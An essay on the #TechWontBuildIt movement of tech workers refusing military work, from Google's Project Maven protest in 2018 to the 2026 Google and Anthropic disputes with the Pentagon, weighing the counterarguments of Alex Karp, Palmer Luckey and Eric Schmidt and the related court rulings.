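# Critics of #TechWontBuildIt: the arguments of Alex Karp, Palmer Luckey and Eric Schmidt against refusing military work

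## What the workers refused, from Project Maven to the Google letter of 2026

#TechWontBuildIt is a hashtag, and the name of a loose movement of technology workers who refuse to build military, policing or surveillance systems that they think harmful. It dates from the summer of 2018, just after Google's workforce had pushed the company out of Project Maven, a programme of the US Department of Defense (the Pentagon) that used AI to analyse drone footage. Many of the people involved work, or used to work, for companies such as Google, Microsoft and Amazon, which sell mostly to civilians.

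Three of the movement's best-known opponents come from the technology industry. Alex Karp is chief executive of Palantir, which sells data-analysis software to armies, intelligence services and immigration authorities. Palmer Luckey made the Oculus virtual-reality headset and in 2017 co-founded Anduril, a weapons company. Both argue that elected governments should decide what a country's armed forces may use, and that refusal helps rival states. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired the Defense Innovation Board, a panel of outside advisers to the defense secretary, from 2016 to 2020. He was still on the board of Google's parent company during the Maven protest. He wants engineers to help write the rules for military AI from inside.

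### Where the hashtag came from

The idea behind #TechWontBuildIt is older than the slogan. In December 2016 Leigh Honeywell, then a security manager at the software company Slack, and several co-organisers drafted the "Never Again" pledge, whose signatories promised not to help the incoming Trump administration build a registry of Muslims or deport immigrants. According to the ACLU, a civil-liberties group, the pledge had roughly 60 signatories on the first day and nearly 3,000 by the end. A month later the Tech Workers Coalition, a volunteer group, protested at Palantir. Karp had just denied that the company would build such a registry, and Palo Alto Online quoted a demonstrator who thought the promise too narrow. On 15 June 2018, in its newsletter *Issue 4* (2018), the coalition criticised the surveillance towers made by Luckey's company, Anduril, which had helped customs agents in Texas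 catch 55 people crossing the border during a ten-week test.

The hashtag seems to date from the following week. According to the Tech Workers Coalition's *Issue 5* (2018), Amazon workers told Jeff Bezos on 21 June that #TechWontBuildIt, though it is unclear whether the workers chose the word or the coalition supplied it. *Amazon Employees Want Jeff Bezos to Stop Selling Rekognition to Law Enforcement* (Gray, 2018) reported that their letter, which did not concern drones, asked Amazon to stop selling facial recognition to the police.

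On 2 July the coalition held two open forums under the hashtag, one in San Francisco and one in Redmond, near Seattle. The Tech Workers Coalition's *Issue 6* (2018) had advertised both. KQED's *In a Direct Challenge to Their Employers, Tech Workers Begin to Organize* reported that more than 100 people came to the San Francisco meeting, many of them too afraid of their employers to give reporters their names. It also reported that a man at the back explained the theory behind the slogan by saying that if they didn't build it, no one would. Critics have disputed that factual claim ever since.

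The workers objected to more than military contracts. *Design Justice* (Costanza-Chock, 2020) lists campaigns against Microsoft's $19.4 million contract with the immigration agency ICE, Salesforce's work for the border agency, Amazon's cloud services for Palantir, and Project Dragonfly, Google's plan for a censored search engine in China. Public anger at the separation of migrant children from their parents drove much of the campaigning that summer. Even a good argument about national defence therefore answers only some of the workers' objections.

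### Project Maven

Bob Work, then deputy defense secretary, started Project Maven in April 2017. The Pentagon was collecting more drone video than its analysts could watch, and Maven's first task was to develop computer-vision software to help them. The software detected objects in the footage and flagged images for a person to review.

In March 2018, the technology site Gizmodo reported Google's part in Project Maven. Liz Fong-Jones, a Google engineer, drew attention to the project in an internal blog post. Many engineers feared that the military would use the technology to pick out people to kill, according to an account carried by the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI. Google replied that the contract was only a test, covered unclassified images and was for "non-offensive" uses.

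The workers protested in a letter to Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, demanding that Google cancel Maven and that it publish and enforce a policy that "neither Google nor its contractors will ever build warfare technology". More than 3,000 employees had signed by early April. In May about a dozen employees resigned, both because they had ethical objections and because they were frustrated at how little management was telling them, according to *Google Employees Resigning Over Controversial Pentagon Contract* (Gray, 2018). By 1 June, when the news came that Google would not renew the contract, the workers' letter had more than 4,000 signatures and a supporting letter from academics had more than 1,000, according to the Tech Workers Coalition's *Issue 2* (2018).

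Later in June Google published its AI principles, which ruled out weapons and any surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms. The workers had won most of what they asked for, but Google let the contract run until March 2019 instead of cancelling it. Palantir then took over the work, according to The Next Web's *Google’s AI researchers told management to refuse classified military work*.

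This took few people. Costanza-Chock reports that about 20 per cent of Google's staff, some 20,000 people, walked out over sexual harassment that November. On those figures, the Maven signatories were about one employee in twenty-five.

### The workers' reasons

The Tech Workers Coalition set out the case at some length in *Tech should not be in the business of war*, an April 2018 petition to Google, Amazon, Microsoft and IBM. The petition closed with only 332 signatures, so it is better evidence of what the activists thought than of how many people agreed with them.

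The petitioners worried most about control over how the technology would be used. Google had promised non-offensive uses, but they answered that they had spent years watching harmless-looking products cause unintended harm. A supplier's promise about use is only as good as its power to keep it, and software that can find a truck in a video frame is equally useful for counting trucks and for bombing them. The petitioners also argued that companies holding the data of users all over the world betray those users' trust if they build offensive technology for one country's military.

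Some workers also objected that they had never agreed to do military work. Eaves (2018) observed in *Tech workers revolt* that people who joined the arms manufacturer Raytheon knew they would be building war machines, whereas the staff of a search or cloud company may learn of their employer's military work years later, from a newspaper. A worker at the networking company Cisco told Lazare, in *AI’s Rise is Being Fueled by the Sprawling U.S. Military State*, that they had lost count of how often colleagues said they had not signed up to help kill people.

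An account that covered only consent would leave out the workers' most serious reason for refusing, which I think is the movement's moral core.

One argument for refusing concerns responsibility. The petitioners pledged never to "just follow orders", and speakers at the San Francisco forum repeatedly cited IBM, whose machines helped Nazi Germany to classify and murder Jews. Engineers know better than the officials who buy a system how it fails, and they may be the only people outside government who know that it exists. If they keep quiet, perhaps nobody else can object. Boag et al. (2022) make a scholarly version of this argument, that employees' collective power can stop technology companies from harming society.

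The workers have never agreed on how far refusal should go. The coalition wanted no military contracts, while others, especially in 2026, would have accepted military work with firm limits.

### Who is refusing

Bloomberg reported in June 2018 that Google engineers had refused to build a security tool meant to win military contracts, a story on the reading list of *Discuss our workplace experiences*, a discussion guide for tech workers. More than 2,000 IBM employees petitioned for the right to opt out of government contracts that violate civil liberties. Workers can also press their employer together, as the Maven signatories did, and a company can decline a contract itself, as Google did in 2018 and the AI company Anthropic did in early 2026, when it rejected the Pentagon's terms.

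The critics' arguments apply much more strongly to some of these acts than to others. The argument that elected governments should decide applies most to a company that sets conditions for the state, and hardly at all to an engineer who asks for a different assignment. Refusal can help a rival state only if the work then goes undone or is done worse, and one worker can seldom cause that. Schmidt's advice to shape the rules from inside is an argument against resigning, but workers who petition for a written policy are already doing something close to what he recommends.

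### From the weapons pledge to "any lawful purpose"

Google moved back towards the Pentagon in stages. In December 2022 it won a share of a $9 billion military cloud contract, alongside Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle. In February 2025 it deleted the passage on weapons and surveillance from its AI principles. Demis Hassabis, head of the company's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, co-wrote a blog post that cited global competition for AI leadership to justify the change. By March 2026 Google was supplying AI agents, built on its Gemini models, to the Pentagon's three million staff for unclassified work.

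In February 2026, about 800 Google employees and 100 from OpenAI signed a joint letter backing Anthropic in its dispute with the Pentagon over mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. On 27 April, more than 580 Google employees, over 20 of them directors or vice presidents, wrote to Pichai asking Google to refuse all classified work. Quartz's *600 Google employees are urging CEO Sundar Pichai to block classified Pentagon* (2026) reports that they also wanted Google to disclose its existing Pentagon contracts and set up a permanent ethics board that included employees. A week later, the letter had about 1,000 signatures.

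Their main argument was technical. Classified networks are air-gapped, meaning they have no connection to the public internet or to Google's own systems, so Google cannot see what users ask the model, what it answers or what anyone does with the answer. The signatories wrote that harmful uses could occur "without our knowledge or the power to stop them". In 2018 Google could at least point out that Maven's images were unclassified. If Google cannot see how the model is used, a better-worded contract would not solve the problem, which is why the signatories asked Google to refuse outright.

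On 28 April the press reported that Google had gone ahead and agreed to let the Pentagon use its models for "any lawful government purpose". The agreement states that the models are not intended for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but legal experts cited in Nolan's *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (2026) said this wording places no enforceable duty on the Pentagon. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI read the terms as requiring Google to remove technical safeguards that block a lawful use, and found the terms looser than the published part of OpenAI's contract. On 1 May the Pentagon named Google among eight companies with agreements for classified networks (EconoTimes, *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny*, 2026).

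Some employees left over the next six months. A Google director left in June with the complaint that Collins (2026) used as a headline, *‘Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'*. In July the research scientist Alex Turner published *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, a long account of trying to stop the deal. He writes that, as part of this effort, he had lunch with Jeff Dean, the company's chief scientist, and drafted a framework of red lines and oversight for government contracts, which Google never evaluated.

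Two more DeepMind researchers resigned in October. Andreas Kirsch told the BBC that Google seemed unable to veto the Pentagon's uses of its AI and seemed to know little about them, according to a Chinese report of the BBC's story (王, 2026, *我为自己的工作感到羞耻*). Google replied that it reviews all public-sector contracts against its AI principles and gives staff safe channels for raising concerns.

The other was Sofia Liguori, whose case shows how a single worker's choices have narrowed. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) reports that Liguori, who worked on routing electricity more efficiently through power grids, stopped work the day after the April announcement, using sick leave and holiday. An engineer in 2018 could ask to stay off Maven, but for someone who improves a general-purpose model in 2026, refusing military work comes close to leaving the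 job, because the same model goes to the Pentagon and to everyone else, and there is no separate military task to turn down.

### Why the workforce has less leverage

Laura Nolan, an engineer who resigned over Maven, told Fortune that workers have less leverage now, and she blames layoffs first. Companies want to move money into AI and think it may replace engineers, so they worry less about engineers threatening to quit. She said Google also learned from 2018 and closed many of the internal mailing lists and the internal social network that staff had used to organise. A current DeepMind researcher added that many colleagues had never heard of the Pentagon deal or the letter against it, because management did not discuss either.

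Competitors' decisions also mattered. In 2018 Google could leave Maven by giving up a contract worth a few million dollars. By May 2026 OpenAI, xAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia had accepted similar terms, and the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which bars a supplier from defense work. Google could tell its staff that everyone else had signed and that refusing was dangerous. These explanations come largely from people on the losing side, and nobody can say how much each contributed. Support may instead have been weaker, as the 2026 letter drew about a quarter as many names as the Maven petition. Fear could account for some of that gap, since a third of the early signatories asked to stay anonymous.

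The workers had reason to be cautious. Google fired 50 workers in 2024 after sit-ins against Project Nimbus, the cloud contract that Google and Amazon hold with the Israeli government, and Microsoft and Cisco have also fired protesters. Pressure has sometimes worked, though. In September 2025 Microsoft cut off some services to an Israeli military intelligence unit, although a newspaper investigation into the unit's mass storage of Palestinians' phone calls probably contributed as much to that decision as the staff campaign.

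Some organisers have concluded that petitions are no longer enough. Gabi Schubiner of No Tech for Apartheid, the campaign against Nimbus, told Lazare that the group now wants a base of workers large enough to withhold labour. Job insecurity weakens individual threats to resign, but it may help the group build that base. *The Future of Tech Labor* (Sum, Konvicka and colleagues, 2025) links the growing precariousness of tech jobs to a rise in union organising.

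Liguori won a smaller concession by speaking to the press in defiance of a lifetime ban on criticising Google. *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* (Breese, 2026) reports that in early November 2026 a Google executive told UK staff that the company would not enforce the ban against people who leave.

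## Karp and Luckey on who should decide

In September 2019, fifteen months after Google said it would leave Maven, Karp attacked the decision in an opinion article for The Washington Post. He was also defending Palantir, because a small group was rallying outside its office every week or so over its work for ICE.

Karp begins with the power of the largest internet companies, which he considers near-monopolies. Many of them hold lucrative government contracts, and employees and activists press them to drop the controversial ones. Executives who give in, he argues, undermine the democratic principles that they and the activists both profess. He contrasts Google with young people who volunteer for the Marines, who may disagree with a mission but do their jobs when the country sends them overseas. Google's executives, he says, earned millions of dollars from Maven and walked away when some of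 the workforce objected.

Karp considers immigration policy a political problem that software companies cannot solve. He wants elected representatives and judges to make such decisions instead of "unelected engineers running global businesses", and says he should not have that authority either. He adds that executives weigh their beliefs together with their commercial interests at home and abroad, so self-interest taints a company's moral stand when it takes some police and military contracts and turns down others.

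Karp also concedes that no company should have to work for the government. He has no quarrel with the Google workers who objected to Maven, or with the people outside his own office. He writes that "no leader should knowingly permit his or her products to be used illegally", and he accepts that society has yet to work out how to manage AI and facial recognition.

The case looks stronger if one imagines executives with different politics. A supplier that disliked an alliance could withhold software from a war that most voters supported, and those voters could not remove its executives. Anyone who wants Google to have that power over drones has to accept that other companies would have it too.

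The complaint that companies pick and choose among government work is harder to defend. If a company may refuse all of it, it is odd to treat refusing some of it as worse. Karp's best answer would be that a company already supplying the state has leverage, because it can threaten to stop. That is a real worry when the state cannot easily replace the supplier, but it hardly applied to Google in 2018, because Palantir was ready to take over the work.

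### Executives or workers

Read literally, Karp accepts in his article that workers may protest as much as they like, and criticizes executives for doing what the workers ask. On this reading, workers have a right to object, but management should never act on their objections.

Karp's position would also require executives to ignore the risk of losing engineers, a business concern they would normally consider. A company can turn down a contract because the margin is thin or the legal risk is high, and Karp would presumably not mind. An executive who drops a project because the people needed to build it would quit is responding to the labour market, and need not have any moral framework to impose on the country.

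TriplePundit, which covers corporate responsibility, took the comparison with the Marines as a claim that Palantir is patriotic and Google is not. But a Marine has volunteered for military service, while most of Google's engineers had signed up to work on search, advertising or cloud software. An American who thinks a war is wrong may decline to enlist, and few people would call that undemocratic. An engineer who asks to stay off Maven seems more like that person than like a Marine who abandons a post.

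Karp has since accepted something close to this. At the World Economic Forum in January 2023, he told people who disagreed with Palantir's mission of serving the West, "Bless you. Don't work here." He also suggested that companies like Palantir put off two-thirds of potential employees, according to *Palantir's CEO has a simple message for Silicon Valley workers* (Gordon, 2023). In 2020, he had told shareholders uneasy about military work to pick another company.

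This is a fair answer to the complaint about consent, at least at Palantir, where applicants know who the customers are. It is a much weaker answer for people whose civilian employer took up military work after hiring them, since they can follow Karp's advice only by quitting.

### What engineers owe the state

Karp made a more demanding argument in *The Technological Republic* (2025), written with Nicholas Zamiska, Palantir's head of corporate affairs. They complain that Silicon Valley, which once worked with the government on national problems, now fixes trivial inconveniences for consumers, as Ma (2025) reported from an essay adapted from the book. Their examples of wasted talent include dating apps and online shopping, according to UTS's *Palintir CEO talks morals* (2025).

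In April 2026 Palantir posted a 22-point summary of the book on X, which drew 32 million views within days. Its central claim is that Silicon Valley could not have prospered without the United States and so has a "moral debt" to it (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Palantir published a mini manifesto calling some cultures 'harmful' and 'middling'*). Karp and Zamiska argue that the American software industry grew out of a partnership between government and private companies, and that this partnership also paid for research behind medicines, rockets and satellites. They conclude that engineers who benefited should help defend the country.

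This argument does apply to workers. In 2019 Karp blamed executives for giving way, but a debt owed by the "engineering elite" falls on individual engineers, including those who politely ask for another assignment. The argument need not contradict his earlier view that no company should have to work for the government, because people can have obligations that nobody may force them to meet.

Engineers' debt to their country does not clearly require them to build weapons. They also repay it through taxes or by writing software for hospitals, and the partnership that Karp and Zamiska praise produced medicines as well as rockets. Karp and Zamiska must therefore also show that military work is what the country most lacks. To support this, they argue that America's adversaries will not pause to debate AI weapons, so the debt argument depends heavily on their view of rival states.

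Karp and Zamiska also suggest moving away from the all-volunteer army, so that everyone shares the risk of war. A column in Deseret News (2026) replied that the United States gave up conscription because forcing young people into wars they thought unjust had torn society apart. It added that only 37 per cent of Americans thought the military action then under way in Iran was justified, and that Congress had not been consulted. This is a problem for the argument that engineers should defer to elected representatives, because in practice they may be deferring to the president alone, on a matter Congress never voted on.

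Karp made his most practical argument at a conference on technology and defense in early March 2026. He warned, with some crude insults, that the government will nationalise AI companies if they destroy white-collar jobs and also refuse to help the military (Gioino, 2026, *Palantir CEO's rant about the Anthropic-Pentagon feud*). He expects the left and right to agree on this even if they agree on nothing else.

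This forecast was reasonable, since a week earlier the Pentagon had threatened to compel one AI company to supply it. But it weakens what Karp wrote in 2019. If elected officials can take over a company that defies them, its executives have not taken the decision away from democracy, because the government must still decide whether the matter is worth a law, a court case or a takeover.

### Luckey's "corporatocracy"

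Luckey made the democratic argument more starkly that same month, in an interview with the New York Post. Angelo (2026), in *Palmer Luckey says Silicon Valley has the Pentagon all wrong*, quotes him saying that a defense company should not go "beyond the law" in deciding whom to work with. Anyone who thinks it should, he said, has given up on democracy and wants a "corporatocracy". He would sell to anyone the US government allowed and to nobody it forbade, because otherwise executives would gain control over foreign policy. He holds this view regardless of who is in the White House.

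This argument is clearly strong when applied to a weapons maker. A company that armed a foreign government against Washington's wishes, or withheld missiles from an ally in the middle of a war, would be running its own foreign policy. But a company that is permitted to sell to a customer can still lawfully refuse, and Luckey needs some further reason to call that refusal an attack on democracy.

Luckey applied the argument to Google's exit from Maven, which he said pointed to a world where Silicon Valley executives had more power over foreign policy than the president. But the Pentagon continued the programme with another supplier, and Google's executives gained no say over drone strikes. Luckey may have meant what would have happened if every capable company had followed Google. That would have been a serious problem for the Pentagon, so the danger he describes depends on how many suppliers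 there are and whether they act together.

### The Anthropic dispute

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is a better test than Maven because, as Angelo notes, their partnership had once been exclusive. Much of the record comes from Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), written for the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California.

US intelligence and defense agencies had used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, since 2024. By January 2026 Anthropic's terms allowed the military to use it for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but they had always ruled out lethal autonomous warfare and the mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that Claude was not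 reliable enough to run autonomous weapons and that surveillance law did not account for AI. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, gave Amodei three days to agree. Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that other suppliers would never hold a veto over the Pentagon. If the company refused, he would either designate it a supply-chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. The threats are hard to reconcile, since together they imply that the company is a danger to national security and essential to it.

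Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth forbade military contractors to do any business with the company. Hegseth wrote that the president and the American people would determine the destiny of the armed forces, "not unelected tech executives". Karp had written almost the same thing in 2019. The formal designations followed in early March, under two separate laws.

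The Pentagon's best evidence concerned control during operations. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the talks, said Anthropic's leaders told him in December that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for an exception to either limit. He also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), press reports identified the contractor as Palantir and the operation as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January. Lin found no sign that Anthropic had tried to stop the operation, and Amodei had told the Pentagon that the company did not object to it. She also found that Anthropic could not see the military's prompts or shut down a deployed model.

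Even so, no commander should have to phone a supplier in an emergency to ask what the software may do. If Anthropic's offer amounted to that, the Pentagon had a good reason to buy from someone else. Karp and Luckey are right about this, and Amodei publicly accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions. The harder question is whether the government may also punish a company for its terms.

### What the courts have decided

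Two courts have given different answers, partly because they applied different laws. On 27 August 2026 Lin ruled for Anthropic, holding that the government had retaliated against the company for its public criticism, denied it a fair process and misused a law that concerns an "adversary" who may "sabotage" military systems. The day after Hegseth signed the designation under that law, Michael had written to Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal, which seems inconsistent with suspecting the company of sabotage. Lin also wrote that the Pentagon was free to choose its own AI supplier. She blocked the government-wide ban and the order to contractors, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

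On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. That designation rests on a 2018 procurement law whose broader definition of risk covers anyone who may "manipulate" a product to deny its function. Bot Mutiny reports that Judge Gregory Katsas held for the majority that Anthropic's motives do not matter. He reasoned that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and that the Pentagon cannot stay on an old version for ever. He found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for rejecting a contract term, not for its opinions on AI safety.

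Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought Congress had aimed the law at deception and subversion, and that a contractor who openly enforces limits on a product engages in neither. She also warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

The ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems and exclude it from defense work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*). The case was still open in mid-November (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Morse (2026), in *The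 D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to rehear the case because it has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.

Katsas adds a point that Luckey's argument lacked in the case of Maven. An AI supplier decides how each successive model will behave, whereas a company that sells trucks has little influence over them after delivery. According to Lawfare's summary of the case, the government says it feared that Anthropic would build in undisclosed limits reflecting its private view of morality. Hidden limits would be serious, because officers could discover them in the middle of an operation. But the limits that led to this dispute were written in a contract, and the Pentagon could read them and choose another supplier.

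Henderson's warning matters for Karp's argument too. In 2019 Karp could say that no company should have to work for the government, but that freedom is worth much less if declining a contract term can get a company labeled a national security risk. The same is true of a workforce's freedom to ask its employer to decline. Employees of OpenAI and Google seem to have recognized this threat, as they filed a brief for Anthropic in their personal capacities. A group of former service secretaries and retired senior officers also filed a brief for the company.

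### How much "lawful" rules out

Karp and Luckey both think the law should set the limits. The workers who backed Anthropic in 2026 doubted that the law was adequate. Amodei had told the Pentagon that AI "fundamentally changes what is possible" in surveillance, in ways that existing law does not address. An agency may hold millions of legally obtained records, each harmless on its own, and until recently it lacked the staff to combine them into a picture of everyone's life. A model can combine them without anyone breaking the rules on collecting them.

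The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, answered in February that the military had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which is illegal, or in autonomous weapons without human involvement, according to WFMD, a Maryland radio station. If so, a written ban would have restricted the military little in practice. The Pentagon objected to letting a supplier add limits beyond those in the law, since the two sides might later disagree about what counts as surveillance or human involvement.

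Critics of refusal reasonably reply that Congress should fix bad surveillance law and companies should not write their own. Karp admitted in 2019 that the rules for AI were unfinished. But Congress may take years to act. Until then, the Pentagon's own lawyers will usually decide what the old law permits in classified work, and the public may never see their reasoning. An engineer who declines to build a surveillance tool in the meantime leaves the government free to build it some other way.

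### Responsibility for the customer

Michael Posner, who directs a centre on business and human rights at New York University, responded to Karp's article with *How Palantir Falls Short of Responsible Corporate Conduct*, published in Forbes. He argues that companies choose whom they do business with and must deal with the harm that follows from those choices. Obeying the law, he writes, is necessary but not enough.

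Karp had already offered a partial defence. He pointed to the privacy protections in Palantir's software and its help in fighting sex trafficking and terrorism, and he said that ICE's use of the platform was limited. These are reasons to think Palantir chose well, but by giving them Karp also conceded Posner's point, because a company that gives reasons for serving a customer has made a judgement about that customer. Karp had made such a judgement before, when he said in January 2017 that Palantir would not build a registry of Muslims, which an elected president might have ordered. He could reply that a registry would have been unconstitutional, but he refused without waiting for a court to rule on it.

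Former employees are the hardest critics for Karp to dismiss. In 2025, Quiroz-Gutierrez reports, 13 of them published an open letter criticising Palantir's work with the Trump administration. That year the government also paid Palantir $30 million, without competitive bidding, for ImmigrationOS, which uses AI to pick out noncitizens and keep track of deportations. Thirteen people are too few to show what the rest of the staff thought, but Karp can't dismiss them as people who wanted only to build search engines, because they had chosen to work for a company that was open about serving the state.

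Karp's advice to objectors is to work somewhere else, and these 13 no longer worked for him. He could add that immigration policy changed because voters elected a new president, which is how democracy is supposed to work. Yet an engineer who joins Palantir under one president cannot know what the next will want from the software. The election authorized the new government to pursue its policy but did not oblige any particular engineer to help.

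## Luckey and Karp on losing ground to rival states

In August 2018, two months after Google said it would leave Maven, Luckey and his Anduril co-founder Trae Stephens published an opinion article in The Washington Post. They argued that refusal would help America's rivals. In a short notice on his website, Luckey wrote that Silicon Valley would often have to pick a side on national security. The argument goes like this:

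1. The country that leads in AI gains military power and the ability to set norms for how others use it.
2. China and Russia direct their engineers towards that lead.
3. The race goes on whether or not American engineers take part.
4. So when Americans refuse, they give ground to those governments and defeat their own aim of peace.

The claim about leadership is now close to official US policy. President Trump's AI Action Plan, which the consultancy American Global Strategies (2026) quotes with approval, predicts that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem "will set global AI standards" and benefit militarily. But a leading country can spread only the norms it has, and workers who ask for limits on surveillance or autonomous weapons are trying to change those norms.

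China steers its technology companies towards military work through its policy of military-civil fusion, which draws civilian technology into the armed forces. In 2019 the acting US defense secretary told the Senate that state control and influence over companies gave Beijing a "direct pipeline" to private technology, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Pentagon Warns Silicon Valley About Aiding Chinese Military*.

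Luckey and Stephens still have to show that refusal leaves American forces with worse technology. If it doesn't, a Google engineer's refusal does the United States no harm, however hard China competes. The best evidence on this point is what happened to Maven after Google left.

### Google's business in China

Some critics also doubted that Google's decision to leave Maven had much to do with principle. Bob Work, who had launched the project as deputy defense secretary, complained in June 2018 that Google's workers objected to Maven but not to the company's new AI research centre in China. Defense One's *Google’s Withdrawal from Pentagon AI Project Risks US Lives, Says Work* (2018) reports that he believed the Chinese military would use anything the centre produced.

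Google denied working with the Chinese military. Elsa Kania, who studied Chinese military technology at the Center for a New American Security, told IEEE Spectrum that there was no definitive public evidence that the military had benefited directly. But she saw a real risk that technology and trained people would reach it indirectly, because some of Google's university partners were committed to military-civil fusion. Work's criticism of the company was fair, but it soon looked outdated as a charge against the workers, because they went on to campaign against Dragonfly, Google's censored search engine for China.

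Luckey made a harsher accusation in July 2022. *Why Anduril’s Palmer Luckey thinks Google and Apple refuse to work with* (Meyer and Murray, 2022) quotes him calling ideology "a smoke screen" for companies that did not want to lose Chinese customers and capital. This may be true of some companies, but it doesn't explain Maven well. Google's executives hoped the project would grow to $250 million a year, according to leaked emails reported by The Intercept (2019). They gave it up after a revolt by staff, who had no Chinese sales of their own to protect. Microsoft, which Luckey named as a company that did work with the Pentagon, had a research centre in China too.

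### Karp and the atomic bomb

Karp (2023) made the rival-states argument at greater length in *Our Oppenheimer Moment*, an essay in The New York Times. He compares the choice over advanced AI with the one faced by the physicists who built the atomic bomb. Albert Einstein and Leo Szilard urged President Roosevelt in 1939 to look into a nuclear weapon quickly, and Karp thinks AI requires the same urgency.

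Karp calls worries about AI "not unjustified" and wants guardrails on AI programs' ability to connect themselves to power grids, defense networks and air traffic control. But he opposes halting development, arguing that America's adversaries "will not pause to indulge in theatrical debates" about military technology. Palantir repeated this claim in its 22-point summary of April 2026.

Karp argues for building weapons as a deterrent. He quotes the game theorist Thomas Schelling, who wrote that "the power to hurt is bargaining power", and infers that a state negotiates best when its opponent knows it can use force. Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote a history of Project Maven, gives an example in Bateman and Manson (2026), *Inside the Pentagon’s AI War Machine*. The commander of US forces in the Indo-Pacific wants autonomous systems that could hold off a Chinese invasion of Taiwan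 for about a month, while reinforcements arrive and diplomats talk. If that prospect persuades Beijing not to invade, the engineers who built the drones will have prevented a war, which is a serious argument against refusing military work for the sake of peace.

Karp complains that many engineers will write algorithms to place advertisements but not software for the Marines. He fears their views have drifted from those of the American public.

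Karp's comparison with the atomic bomb helps him less than he seems to think. He quotes Oppenheimer's remark that scientists build what is "technically sweet" and argue about what to do with it only afterwards, and Oppenheimer's admission that the physicists had "known sin". A worker could reasonably take these quotations as a reason to have that argument before building anything. Schelling's point is also about the ability to hurt an opponent, which a country can have without being ahead. Karp needs the weaker claim that America must not fall so far behind that its threats stop being credible.

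Karp's account of Maven also creates a problem for his own side. Robert Work had described the project as a way of sorting video, the least objectionable task the Pentagon could find. Karp calls it "a critical system for planning and executing special forces operations". If Karp is right, the workers who thought they were helping to choose targets understood the project better than the people reassuring them.

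### Maven after Google

Manson told Hendrix (2026), in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, that Google had two jobs on Maven. It supplied algorithms that labelled objects in drone video, and the Pentagon hoped it would also build a map, similar to Google Earth, on which officers could see those objects and act on them. Different companies took on these jobs.

Google's algorithms continued to support operations in Afghanistan until its contract ended in 2019. Another company then maintained them until Apple bought it in early 2020 and stopped the work, according to *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, Kraus's (2026) review of Manson's book. Microsoft began Maven work in 2019 for about $30 million, and Amazon in 2020 for about $20 million, Data Center Dynamics reports. Google's withdrawal was only partial. In an email obtained by The Intercept, an executive said that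 the contractor taking over would run some of the work on Google's ordinary cloud service, and that Google's ethics reviewers had approved this.

Maven's chief, the Marine colonel Drew Cukor, telephoned Palantir about the map. Palantir took some persuading, because it wanted to analyse the data as well as display it. It spent about six months building a pilot in competition with other companies, and the pilot became the Maven Smart System. Poulson (2023), in *Pentagon certified Palantir as only supplier for artificial intelligence targeting tool*, doubts that Palantir simply took over from Google, since public records do not make clear what Amazon and Microsoft went on doing. But Google's exit, which Karp attacks, certainly helped his company. Palantir's business with the Pentagon had seemed to be winding down, and one member of the Maven team told Manson that the project "brought Palantir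 back to life".

Google's exit from Project Maven probably caused some delay, but nobody seems to have measured it. The most serious accusation concerns an American drone strike that killed ten Afghan civilians in August 2021, during the withdrawal from Kabul. A member of the Maven team wrote that they would have lived if Google's resistance had not delayed the use of AI on drone cameras.

That is possible, but the software would have had to be running on that drone's video and recognise the civilians, and the people in charge would have had to heed it. Kraus reports that early Maven detections were wrong more than half the time and that special operators in Somalia disconnected the first version. Manson told Hendrix that the system stayed "extremely shonky" for years. Apple's purchase also interrupted the work.

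Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who had directed Maven, sounded fairly relaxed about the episode in November 2019. FedScoop's *Google’s departure from Project Maven was a ‘little bit of a canary’* reports that he was pleased with what Google had delivered and preferred to have had the quarrel then than on the verge of a war.

Palantir's Maven contracts then grew quickly. The figures below come from Poulson for the years up to 2023 and from *Pentagon Expands Use of Palantir AI in New Defense Contract* (2026) for later years.

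| Date | Award to Palantir | Value |
|---|---|---|
| September 2020 to November 2022 | Project Maven contract | $91.2 million |
| May 2023 | Maven Smart System, bought without competition | $13 million |
| May 2024 | Five-year contract | $480 million |
| Later in 2024 | Expansion | About $100 million |
| May 2025 | Increase in the contract's ceiling | Up to $795 million |

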